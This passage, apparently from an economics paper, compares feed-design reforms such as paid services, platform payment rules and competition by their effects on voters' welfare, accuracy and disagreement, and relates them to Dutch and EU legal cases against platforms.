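| Paid service at the highest price she would accept | 0 | 73% | 39% |
| Platform paid for how useful its information is | 0 | 92% | 14% |
| Platform paid for usefulness minus the value of her time | 0.24 | 73% | 39% |
| Design rules that double the real cost of her time | 0 | 74% | 38% |
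| Design rules that make her act as if that cost had doubled | 0.24 | 74% | 38% |

Every reform that makes these voters better off also makes them less accurate and more likely to disagree. They gain because they stop reading sooner, but reading less leads them to make more mistakes. The paid service and the rules that only add inconvenience reduce accuracy without making voters better off. Competition does best on all three aims combined, since voters keep about half of the benchmark gain and still vote correctly 87% of the time.

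Under these reforms, people disagree more often but more mildly, because the beliefs of those who vote differently are closer together. A reform could therefore increase disagreement and still reduce affective polarisation.

The conflict between welfare and accuracy comes from assuming that the platform's signals are as reliable as users think. Where popular posts are misleading, as in Germano and colleagues' model, a lower reward for sharing makes what people read more accurate and less divided, though the platform loses engagement. A regulator would need to know which of these assumptions fits a particular feed and subject to predict what a reform will do.

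The legal cases have other aims. The Dutch judges protected autonomy and the freedom to gather information, while the Commission's findings against TikTok concern wellbeing. Figures on how many people switch feeds or how long they scroll may be enough to check compliance, but they can't show whether people are better informed or less divided.
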